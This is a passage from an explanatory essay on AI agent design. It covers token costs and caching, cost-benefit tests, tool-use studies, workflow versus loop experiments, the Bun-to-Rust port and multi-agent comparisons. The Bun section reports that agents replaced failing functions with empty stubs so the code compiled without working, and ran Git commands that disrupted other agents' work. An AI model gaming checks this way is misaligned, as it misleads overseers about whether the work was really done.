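A loop costs more than its number of calls suggests, because each call rereads everything before it. Suppose the first prompt has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000 tokens of tool calls and results. The first call reads 2,000 tokens, the second 3,000 and the twentieth 21,000. Together they read 230,000, which is 115 times as many as a single call. With a prompt of *P* tokens, *d* tokens added per step and *n* calls, the total is

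input tokens = *nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so a run of 40 calls reads 860,000 tokens, nearly four times as many as a run of 20. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) uses almost the same formula to estimate its agents' costs, treating the prompt as one more turn.

Caching makes the rereading cheaper. If a request begins with exactly the same tokens as the one before, the provider can reuse its earlier computation for that part and charge less for it. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, write the cost of a run as

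cost = *U* + *cC* + *pO*

where *U* is the number of fresh input tokens, *C* the number of cached ones and *O* the number of output tokens. The prices *c* and *p* are relative to a fresh input token. On the price lists they cite, *c* is between 0.025 and 0.1, and output costs five to six times as much as fresh input.

In the 20-call example, each token is fresh the first time a call reads it and cached after that. This gives 2,000 + 19 × 1,000 = 21,000 fresh tokens and 209,000 cached ones. At *c* = 0.1, the input costs as much as 21,000 + 20,900 = 41,900 fresh tokens:

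| Calls | Input tokens read | Cost at *c* = 0.1 | Cost at *c* = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 230,000 | 41,900 | 26,225 |
| 40 | 860,000 | 122,900 | 61,475 |

The run of 20 calls still costs 13 to 21 times as much as the single call, not counting output. Caching multiplies most of the squared term by *c* but doesn't remove it. Storing tokens in the cache can also cost extra, so the saving is greatest in long runs.

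In practice, most of the tokens an agent processes are context it has already read. In the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses, cache reads made up 94.75% of all tokens and output made up 0.36%. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) estimates that caching cut one company's bill for Claude by 88.6%.

Deleting old material from the context can raise the cost, because a cache works only up to the first changed token. If the harness deletes 1,000 tokens of old output that come before another 5,000, the provider has to process those 5,000 again. At *c* = 0.1, that adds the price of 4,500 uncached tokens. Each later call saves the price of only 100, so the deletion pays for itself after 45 more calls. When Yang and colleagues hid all but the latest ten tool results from coding agents, the cost for two models fell by 19% and 25% if cached tokens had no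 discount. With cached tokens at a tenth of the price, it rose by 116% and 87%.

Adding material before the first call can also raise costs. In one experiment, agents given a package of relevant code at the start did 18–34% less reading and searching. Their runs still cost 33–42% more, because every call included the package until the harness removed it, and they did not fix a measurably greater share of the bugs. Runs with a much smaller package of three functions cost about the same as runs with none. A shop can therefore safely load a short order record before the first call, but loading the customer's whole history may add cost without improving the result.

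The cost of a run is also hard to predict. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real programming problems. On average, the most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and some runs used up to 30 times as many tokens as others on the same problem. Beyond a moderate level, extra spending didn't improve accuracy, and the expensive runs repeatedly viewed and edited the same files. When asked to predict their own token use, the models guessed too low, and the correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39. The models generally spent more on problems that none of them solved than on problems that all of them solved, so a budget based only on successful runs would be too small.

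### Comparing a loop with a simpler design

Put together, the benefits and costs give a simple test. Let *p*₁ be the loop's chance of success and *p*₀ that of the simpler design, and let *V* be the value of a success. A loop is worth its cost when

(*p*₁ − *p*₀) · *V* > (*C*₁ − *C*₀) + (*H*₁ − *H*₀)

*C* is the cost of running each design, including delay. *H* is the expected harm, which is the sum of each harmful mistake's probability times the loss it causes. A failure that only wastes tokens counts under *C*. A legal duty to describe the procedure in advance rules out the loop, whatever the formula gives.

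For ordinary refunds, the fixed workflow already gives the right answer, so the gain from an agent is about zero and any extra cost makes it not worth using. The workflow sends all unusual requests to staff. Suppose an agent could settle half of these, saving £4 of staff time on each one it settled, and used 5p more in tokens per request. The gain would be 0.5 × £4, or £2 per request. If the agent wrongly paid or refused £38 in 2% of cases, the expected harm would be 76p per request and the loop would be worth having, but it would not be at error rates above about 5%. With these invented numbers, the shop should keep its workflow for ordinary refunds and try an agent on the rest.

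Anthropic is keener and calls customer support a natural fit for agents. It argues that support needs conversation and outside information, that code can handle refunds, and that companies can measure success by counting resolved cases. Some companies charge only for resolved cases. I would be wary of relying on that count alone. A customer who is wrongly told that the shop has already refunded the order may give up, and the case may then count as resolved, though the shop can correct for this.

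A loop can be worth its cost when fixing an unfamiliar software bug. Suppose a single call, given the bug report and the likeliest file, fixes the bug 20% of the time, an agent fixes it 60% of the time, and a fix saves £100 of a developer's time. The agent then gains an average of £40 per bug. If it uses £3 more in tokens, and 5% of its runs produce a change that passes the tests but later causes £200 of damage, the added cost and harm come to at most £13. If the same agent worked directly on a live payroll system, where a bad change cost £5,000, the expected harm would be £250, and the loop would no longer be worth its cost.

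Harm is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. A shop can measure success on a few hundred old requests, but a mistake that happens once in 10,000 runs probably wouldn't appear in a trial that small. If that mistake costs £100,000, it adds £10 to the expected harm of every run.

### Whether models can tell when they need a tool

The chance of success depends partly on whether the model makes the right tool calls. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, tested this by having seven models describe 500 entities taken from real chat logs. Each model answered once without web search, once with a compulsory search, and once with a free choice. They also worked out the score from picking the better of the first two answers each time:

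| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

When the models chose whether to search, GPT-5.5 did no better than when it never searched, and GPT-OSS-120B did worse than when it always searched. For entities that GPT-OSS-120B already described well, searching made 32% of the descriptions worse. The hindsight score, which takes the better of two answers, somewhat exaggerates the room for improvement because some answers are better only by luck.

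Models sometimes call tools they don't need and fail to call tools they do need. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, asked four small models each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary if any of the ten answers was wrong. The models' choices departed from this standard on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Qwen3-8B made an unnecessary call on 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, while Llama-3.2-3B skipped a necessary one on 39.0%.

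Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* that telling a model to use tools sparingly cut necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. For one model, each call avoided reduced accuracy about 2.5 times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activations before the model began to write could rank a task that needed a tool above one that didn't 89–96% of the time. Using the classifier to steer the model cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. This method requires access to the activations, which developers using closed models usually don't have.

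Merely offering a tool can change a model's answers. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 easy questions. The models got 98.2% right without a tool, but 63.5% with a related but useless tool available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool only 7.8% of the time. For example, it could name an anemometer without a tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. Two of the six models were almost unaffected, and a one-sentence instruction about the tool's scope recovered most of the lost answers. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) finds a different effect, in which the surrounding prompt creates a default towards calling a tool, and the user's request then has to suppress that default.

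Most of these experiments used small or older models on single questions, so they are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models choose tools in a long run. They do support hard-coding a call that the developer knows is always needed. For the other calls, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a wasted call and a wrong direct answer do different amounts of harm and need separate thresholds. In the refund system, an unnecessary lookup costs a fraction of a penny and a skipped one can cost £38, so the model should lean towards making the lookup.

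### Simple designs or general loops

Anthropic advises developers to start with the simplest design that could work and add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results. The best argument for this is that the formula above uses *p*₀, which developers can't know until they have built and tested the simple design. A single call takes little time to build, and its failures show what to add. If the replies lack facts that every request needs, code can fetch them. If different requests need different sequences of steps, a loop may help. A developer who starts with a successful agent can't tell whether one call would have done as well. Simple designs are also easier to debug, and errors have fewer steps in which to compound.

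The opposing argument is that a workflow depends on its developers' guesses about what customers will ask and what models can't do, and both go out of date. The customer with the broken lamp and the missing one needs a new branch, and the next odd message may need another. A ten-line loop with a few good tools can handle all of these, and it may get better when the shop switches to a better model, while the workflow will still be limited to its original four labels. On this view, the hours spent building branches are wasted, because a stronger model will soon make them unnecessary. Even Anthropic accepts that fixed workflows lose flexibility on edge cases and new situations.

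The advice to start simple depends on requests being fairly regular and on someone catching the ones that aren't. If most of the shop's customers wrote messages like the one about the lamps, the workflow would send nearly everything to staff and save very little.

Better models don't always help a loop more than they help a simpler design, though the case for general loops depends on this. In Wu and colleagues' test, compulsory search raised GPT-OSS-120B's score by 0.15 but GPT-5.5's by only 0.01, because GPT-5.5 did so well without it. When a loop supplies knowledge that a better model might already have, progress can make the loop unnecessary. But even a better model can't know that a bank returned a payment yesterday without looking it up, so in such cases a better model makes the loop more useful.

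A plain loop needs less engineering only if somebody has already built safe tools and good checks. When Anthropic built an agent for a set of programming tasks, it spent more time on the tools than on the overall prompt. For example, the model kept making mistakes with relative file paths until the developers changed the tool to require absolute ones.

### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code and has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025, so this is partly a company's account of its own product.

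The project met most of the conditions for a loop unusually well. Nobody could have listed the steps in advance, because the first complete translation failed to compile, with about 16,000 errors. The agents worked on a separate branch, so Sumner could have discarded everything. Above all, Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and didn't depend on the language Bun itself was written in, so the same suite of more than a million checks could test both versions. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the agents hadn't skipped any.

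The work used 5.9 billion fresh input tokens, 72 billion cached ones and 690 million output tokens, at a cost of about $165,000. This matches prices of $10 per million fresh input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, rereading cached input accounted for about 44% of the bill, and without the cache discount the total would have been about $810,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, but also writes that the team would never have done this and would have kept fixing bugs one at a time. The fairer comparison is therefore between $165,000 and the value of a more stable Bun. By July, the new version had fixed 128 bugs that were still present in the last Zig release.

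No fixed script could have repaired those 16,000 errors, as supporters of general loops can point out, but Sumner didn't use a plain loop either. Code and a human set the order of the stages, and the agents decided how to do the work within each one. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files. He then ran about 50 separate workflows, one for each stage. In each workflow, one agent typically wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it and another applied the corrections. Up to 64 agents ran at once.

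Sumner also had to step in repeatedly. Within minutes of starting the full run, agents were running Git commands that interfered with each other's uncommitted work, so Sumner banned those commands. Later, when the goal was to get the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stubs. The stubs compiled but didn't do the functions' work, so Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The compiler was an outside check, but a weak one until the tests could run.

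The Rust port went into wide use. Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun version and the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code. The port had passed the whole test suite but still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Zig ran the code inside an assertion in every build, but Rust removed it from release builds, which broke a feature that reloads web pages during development.

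## Experiments comparing single calls, workflows and agents

Sumner ported Bun only once, so nobody knows how well a fixed script or a plain loop would have done the same job. Researchers can compare such designs by giving them the same tasks and model. Fixed workflows did best in two comparisons from 2026, but both used models well behind the current best and tasks whose steps the developers understood in advance. In software repair, a fixed workflow matched or beat the open-source agents of 2024, but agents have since overtaken it.

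### Nineteen tasks with the same tools

*Learning to Construct Practical Agentic Systems* (Kumar, Lei and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on 19 tasks, including financial calculations, medical records, scheduling and customer support. Every design used DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model. Over about six weeks, each coauthor took one to three benchmarks, built tools for them and wrote a workflow that called the tools in an order set by code. Some tools were ordinary Python functions, and others were model calls that received only part of the context.

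The second design was a ReAct loop with the same tools, in which the model chose the order. The third was a single call with the loop's prompt and no tools. On test cases held back during development, the workflows averaged 0.64 correct and cost $0.70 per 100 cases. The loop averaged 0.56 at $1.66, and the single call 0.47 at $0.44.

Kumar and colleagues also tuned a prompt for the single call by hand, which raised its average to 0.56, the same as the loop, for a little under $0.50. (Some of these prompts needed a second call to extract the answer.) The averages hide large differences between tasks:

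| Task | Fixed workflow | ReAct loop | Untuned single call | Tuned single call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial questions (FinQA) | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| US income tax (Rulearena Tax) | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Patient records (MedAgentBench) | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Working out dates | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Questions about a small table | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
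| Online shop support (τ-bench retail) | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Average of all 19 tasks | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.56 |

The workflow beat the loop on 12 of the 19 tasks, by the widest margin on FinQA, where the model has to calculate a number from a company's financial report. The steps are much the same each time: find the figures, set up the calculation and run code to do the arithmetic. The workflow cost $0.12 per 100 questions, slightly less than the single call. The loop cost $0.95 and got fewer answers right than a model with no tools. Kumar and colleagues report that the loop's tool calls often failed because the model made errors in their syntax or meaning.

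MedAgentBench shows why some tasks need tools. The model has to look up a patient's data or place an order in a hospital record system, so a call without tools scored zero regardless of its prompt. But the task didn't need a loop, because code could make the lookups. The workflow scored 0.18 higher than the loop and cost almost the same.

The loop did better by nine questions out of 100 on the date puzzles, which describe a date indirectly in ordinary prose. The most likely reason is that the wording varies, so different puzzles need different operations and a fixed order suits only some of them. On questions about a small table, a single call easily beat both other designs. The whole table fits into one context, and splitting the work across several calls probably only added chances to lose information.

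The online shop is closest to the refund example, with simulated customers who ask to return, change or cancel orders. The loop scored 0.56 and the workflow 0.52, a difference of about two cases in a test set of 54. The loop also cost nearly 50% more. Even the workflow let a model choose between several variants of the procedure. On this evidence, neither design is clearly better for customers with varied requests.

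Kumar and colleagues also tested the open-loop plan described earlier, in which the model wrote a complete program of tool calls for each case before seeing any results. It averaged 0.49 in accuracy at $0.90, so choosing each step after seeing the last result raised accuracy by about 0.07 and nearly doubled the cost.

### How much of the lead came from tuning

Besides their fixed order, the workflows had the advantage that the coauthors had spent weeks improving them, while the loop ran on a default prompt that left out what they had learned about how to do each task. On the tax problems, tuning the prompt raised the single call's score from 0.11 to 0.47, and suggesting a procedure raised it to 0.55, above the workflow's score. So at least on this task, a model given the procedure didn't need code to enforce it. The tuned single call beat the workflow on nine of the 19 tasks.

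The tools may also have suited the workflow better than the loop. On eight of the tasks, Kumar and colleagues gave the loop a new set of tools that a model had written after reading records of earlier runs. The loop's average rose from 0.44 to 0.54, almost level with the hand-built workflow's 0.55. It also became far more expensive, at $11.17 per 100 cases against $0.49, though one task accounted for most of that. Workflows that a program had written or improved did better still.

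The unequal tuning partly reflects real practice. Developers can test a workflow one step at a time, whereas Kumar and colleagues found loops slow and expensive to tune, with some badly planned experiments costing hundreds of dollars. A team with six weeks and a modest budget might well build a workflow that performs better than its loop. But the gap of 0.08 between the workflow's and the loop's averages doesn't measure the effect of letting the model choose the next step, because the developers had also put more of their own knowledge into the workflow.

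### Twenty questions about code

*Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026) varies how much a model decides when helping programmers search their code. It uses Joern, which turns a program into a searchable graph. Programmers can use Joern to find out how a user's input reaches a database, for example, but they have to write the query in a specialised language that few people know and that is rare in models' training data.

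Narasimhan compared three ways of getting from an English question to an answer:

- The model writes the query itself, with the help of documentation and examples.
- The model fills in a short form with fixed fields, such as the type of question, the method to search and the start and end of the data's path. Ordinary code turns the form into a query.
- An agent gets five search tools and up to ten steps, and writes the final answer.

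The first two designs could retry up to three times after an error. The form is a small fixed workflow, in which the model interprets the question and code does everything else. There were 20 questions about two real Java programs, and each model answered every question three times:

| Model | Writes the query | Fills in a form | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43.3% | 58.3% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.0% | 55.0% | No usable result |
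| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.7% | 35.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.0% | 35.0% | 15.0% |

With Qwen 72B, the agent used about eight times as many tokens as the form on average and four times at the median. Its runs ranged from 3,081 to 42,790 tokens. The small models gained little from the form because they often couldn't fill it in correctly. Between 35% and 47% of their attempts failed for this reason or a similar one.

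Narasimhan found three recurring problems in the agent's runs. Sometimes a tool returned a long list of partly relevant results and the model drew the wrong conclusion from it. Sometimes the model kept collecting background information instead of answering, and 8 of Qwen 72B's 60 runs reached the ten-step limit this way. In other runs a tool returned the right answer, but the model misread or reformatted it in its reply. Narasimhan also suspects that small errors added up over the steps, though the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

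Some of the reformatted answers may have been good enough for a programmer. The test compared the agent's written reply with the exact output of a correct query. This was a stricter standard than the other designs faced, because their queries ran directly. Accepting partial overlap raised the agent's score from 25% to 35%, still well below the form's.

The sample is small, and 60 runs on 20 questions are not 60 independent tests, especially at temperature zero. With Qwen 72B, the form led direct query writing by nine runs, but eight of those came from questions about how data flows through a program, for which the form had special fields. The two designs performed almost equally on the other 13 questions.

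Narasimhan also wrote the questions, the form and the code that converts it, and that code covers every question in the test. The agent never solved a question that the form couldn't, so adding it as a backup would not have solved any more. But the test had no questions outside the form's range, so it can't show how an agent would handle one. The result is good evidence for using a form when a developer knows what people will ask, at least with models like the four tested, which were all open models of a generation already old when the study appeared.

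### Software repair

For a while, fixed workflows did as well as agents or better at repairing software bugs. SWE-bench, the usual test, consists of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source projects. A system receives a report or request along with the project's code and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits. The testers then check the patch by running the project's tests.

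Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, argued that the agents of the time were needlessly complicated. An agent could take 30 or 40 turns on one bug, often with few checks on whether its actions made sense, and one wrong turn could mislead all the later ones. Developers also had trouble finding which turn had gone wrong. Their alternative, also called Agentless, always works in the same order:

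1. A model reads the report and a list of the project's files and picks the most suspicious ones. A text search adds others.
2. The model narrows these files down to classes and functions, and then to the places to edit.
3. It writes several candidate patches.
4. It writes tests that should reproduce the bug. Code runs them along with the project's existing tests and uses the results to choose a patch.

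Agentless fixed 96 of the 300 bugs (32%) in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, at about $0.70 per bug. This was the best result of any open-source system, and OpenAI then adopted Agentless for its own measurements. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* announced a cleaned-up set of 500 tasks and called Agentless the best open-source system on it.

The order had reversed by January 2025, when OpenAI's *o3-mini system card* gave results for one model in both designs. With the Agentless pipeline, o3-mini fixed 39% of the tasks, and with an internal set of tools for editing and debugging files in a loop, it fixed 61%. The loop used a slightly different version of the model, and OpenAI had built the loop for this kind of work, but 22 percentage points is a large gap for those differences to explain. In the loop, o3-mini also beat the larger model o1, which fixed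 48% with Agentless.

| Date | Model | Design | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless | 33.2% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Agentless | 39% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | Loop with editing tools | 61% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Loop with a command line | 97.0% |

The latest results come from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a leaderboard run by a company that tests models. Its harness, mini-SWE-agent, is a very simple loop in which the model searches files, edits them and runs tests using only a command line. Claude Opus 5 used about 1.1 million tokens and $1.29 per task. GPT-5.6 Luna fixed 93% for 4 cents a task, far less than Agentless had cost in 2024.

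The case against loops now depends much more on the model than it did. In the same harness, scores ranged from 7.8% for the weakest model to 97% for the strongest. GPT-OSS-120B scored 33.6%, about what GPT-4o had scored with Agentless. A more elaborate harness didn't raise the score. Claude Opus 4.8 fixed 88.6% in the plain loop and 85.8% in Claude Code, although Claude Code cost about a third as much. In the SWE-bench Pro results that Zhang and colleagues cite, by contrast, Claude Code helped an earlier model a great deal.

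A capable model in a loop can respond to a failed test by looking in another file and trying again. Agentless uses test results only to choose among patches it has already written, so if it picked the wrong files at the start, none of the patches will work. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) also notes that such pipelines struggle when a repair needs several rounds of changes.

The 97% score may overstate how well models fix unfamiliar bugs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) warned that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the problems or their solutions during training. Contamination could raise the score of any design, so it doesn't explain the gap between the two o3-mini results, but it does make the later scores less reliable. Vals AI also didn't run a fixed pipeline on the 2026 models, so we don't know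 how far behind one would be today.

Fixed steps remained useful for training. *Kimi-Dev* found that training a model on the separate stages of Agentless made it easier to train as an agent later, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) still used a simplified version of the pipeline to train and test its models. Some structure can also help a loop. *XFlow* (2026) added an executable protocol to mini-SWE-agent so that the model couldn't simply skip practices such as running the relevant tests, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 77.4% to 79.8%.

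*OOPMAS* (2026) reports a similar reversal on a mixed set of tasks. It compares workflows that a model writes afresh for each question with AFlow, which searches for one good workflow in advance and uses it for every question. With the small model GPT-5-nano, the fixed workflow won by 65.4% to 51.0%, because the workflows the model wrote were unreliable. With GPT-5.2, the newly written workflows reached 92.4%, about 27 points ahead of the fixed workflow, which stayed at roughly 65%. The paper is testing its own system, and writing a new workflow isn't the same as choosing each step from the last result, but supporters of general loops would predict that a fixed workflow gains little from a better model.

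### One agent or several

A developer can also divide the work among several agents, such as one to plan, others to research and another to check the results. Each has its own instructions and usually its own context. Using several agents adds model calls and messages, so a fair comparison is with a single agent that has the same budget.

Some multi-agent workflows gain little from giving each role a separate model call. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tested workflows in which the same model plays every role by running them in a single conversation, adding the instructions for each new role at the end. On six sets of coding, maths and reading questions, GPT-4o mini averaged 78.9% running AFlow's workflows as separate calls and 77.7% running them in one conversation. The single conversation cost about 35% less, assuming ideal caching, because it could reuse cached text.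 Workflows designed for a single conversation averaged slightly higher than those run as separate calls.

The paper also proves that one conversation can reproduce the team exactly if the tools are deterministic, the sampling is the same, and routing depends only on the visible history. The proof is simple because it also assumes that every role sees the same full history. Both versions then give the same model the same input at every step, so the outputs have the same probabilities. Real teams often break this assumption because each agent sees only part of the history. Because code still chooses the next role, the "single agent" in these experiments is a fixed workflow in the sense used here.

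The largest comparison of teams with a single agent is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, who tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 260 configurations. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, and kept the tools, prompts and total number of turns the same. The team's effect depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Change from one agent to a team |
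|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| Office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Web research | −35% to +9% |
| Software repair | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

In financial analysis, the average score rose from 0.349 with one agent to 0.631 with a team led by an orchestrator, a relative increase of 81%. Different agents can analyse different parts of a company's accounts at the same time, and the orchestrator can then combine their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each action depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The messages between agents used up turns needed for the task.

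Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that predicts when more agents help. In their regression, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect falls to zero at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to about 45% accuracy. Below that a team tends to help, and above it a team tends to do harm, because the single agent leaves fewer errors to correct while the cost of coordination remains.

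The rule is less reliable than its precise figure makes it seem. The regression explained only about 37% of the variation in scores that weren't used to fit it, and the two coding benchmarks used just 20 tasks per configuration. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the term behind the threshold is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for some results being related. They also tested the rule on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, after publishing their plan for the experiment.

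Yang and Shi's team of agents had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that used the database and an adviser on company policy. Over about 7,950 conversations with six models, the team did worse than a single agent in 12 of the 13 valid combinations of model and company, and tied in the other. In the main analysis, it scored 28 percentage points lower on average. In the two cases where the 45% rule predicted a gain, it scored 13 and 22 points lower. When Yang and Shi removed the token limit in those cases, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens.

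A better design might have improved the team's results. The orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change a record, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi had prepared a corrected version but didn't run the full experiment on it. For a shop handling refunds, the most relevant finding is that the adviser and the division of labour didn't measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database, since preventing those changes is the main reason to want a second agent there.

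A team may help when one agent's context has become too long. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave both designs the same number of thinking tokens, and teams became competitive only when the single agent used its context badly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proposes a simple theory in which a longer context makes one agent less reliable, while splitting the work loses some information at every handoff. A team does better when the first loss is larger than the second. On a bookkeeping task, separate measurements of the two losses correctly predicted which design would do better, and predicted the team's success rate to within 9 percentage points.

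Results on older models go out of date quickly here too. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a single agent completed 62.9% of the tasks in WorkBench, the office benchmark. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7%, so a team of agents could add at most 2.3 points. Harder tasks still leave room for improvement. In *Do More Agents Help?* (2026), every fixed team running the open model Qwen3-32B did worse than a single agent on GAIA, a set of research questions. In a separate run, Claude Code used GPT-4.1 and created its own helper agents. It answered 66.7% of the questions, compared with 46.7% for the best of the other systems. That run had different time limits and software, so it's unclear how much the helpers contributed.

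The few direct comparisons on strong recent models slightly favour a single agent. In *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026), Claude Opus 5 translated scientific code both in a loop and in a multi-agent workflow. The loop produced the same deliverable in about the same time per file, for about 40% of the cost. The comparison used only one run of each, and the agent in the loop mostly followed guidance written for the workflow.

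*Autonomous agents for electricity-system planning* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on planning the electricity supply of eight regions and countries. For the base year, a single agent and a team of agents chose plans that cost the same in five of them. In the other three, New York, Mexico and South Africa, the team's plan cost slightly more.

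## How success falls as steps are added

An agent that rarely makes mistakes can still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to go wrong. The simplest model assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability *p*, that steps are independent, and that a single error makes the run fail. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, an agent completes ten steps 90% of the time but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

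To find the length at which success falls to some level *s*, set *p*ⁿ = *s* and take logarithms of both sides:

*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For 50% success at *p* = 0.99, this gives −0.6931 / −0.01005, or 69 steps. At *p* = 0.999 it gives 693.

| Accuracy per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps | Less than 1 step |
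| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 69 steps | 1 step |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 693 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps |

People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. In 2023, the AI researcher Yann LeCun used similar assumptions to argue that models which write one token at a time are "doomed". Sinha and colleagues use the arithmetic to argue that progress is faster than it looks. Halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. A rise in accuracy from 99% to 99.9% therefore makes the feasible task ten times as long, though it would hardly show on a test of single steps.

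### Recovering from errors

The assumption that one error ruins the run is too harsh for an agent that can see the results of its actions. Suppose it goes wrong on 1% of steps but notices and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any damage. Only one step in a thousand is now fatal. If *e* is the error rate and *r* the share of errors that the agent repairs, the effective accuracy is 1 − *e*(1 − *r*), which for *e* = 0.01 gives:

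| Share of errors repaired | Effective accuracy | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 69 steps |
| 50% | 0.995 | 138 steps |
| 90% | 0.999 | 693 steps |
| 99% | 0.9999 | 6,931 steps |

The main argument for feedback is that it lets an agent repair its errors. A program that follows a fixed plan whatever the results can't do this, so its successful runs are short. When the agent tried to pay a customer £38 a second time, the refund tool rejected the payment, so the error used up one step and lost no money.

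The calculation assumes that checking introduces no errors. If a reviewer also rejects 1% of the good steps, and the agent breaks a tenth of those while trying to fix them, the fatal errors that remain at a 90% repair rate nearly double. The length at which half of runs succeed then drops from 693 steps to about 350. Repair also requires the agent to act on the evidence it gets, and the agents in Wang and colleagues' sample usually didn't. That sample contained only failed runs, so agents in general probably repair more errors.

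### Measuring length in human time

Steps are an awkward unit for comparing real tasks because one tool call may change a single line of code while another runs a thousand tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, therefore measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages their successful times. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

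*S*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

*S*(*t*) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which agents usually finish several times faster. The people METR timed lacked the background knowledge of someone already in the job, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire.

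METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which reported that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler explanation of METR's results, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work. This chance is the hazard, meaning the risk of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, success halves with every additional *h* of task length:

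*S*(*t*) = 0.5^(*t* / *h*)

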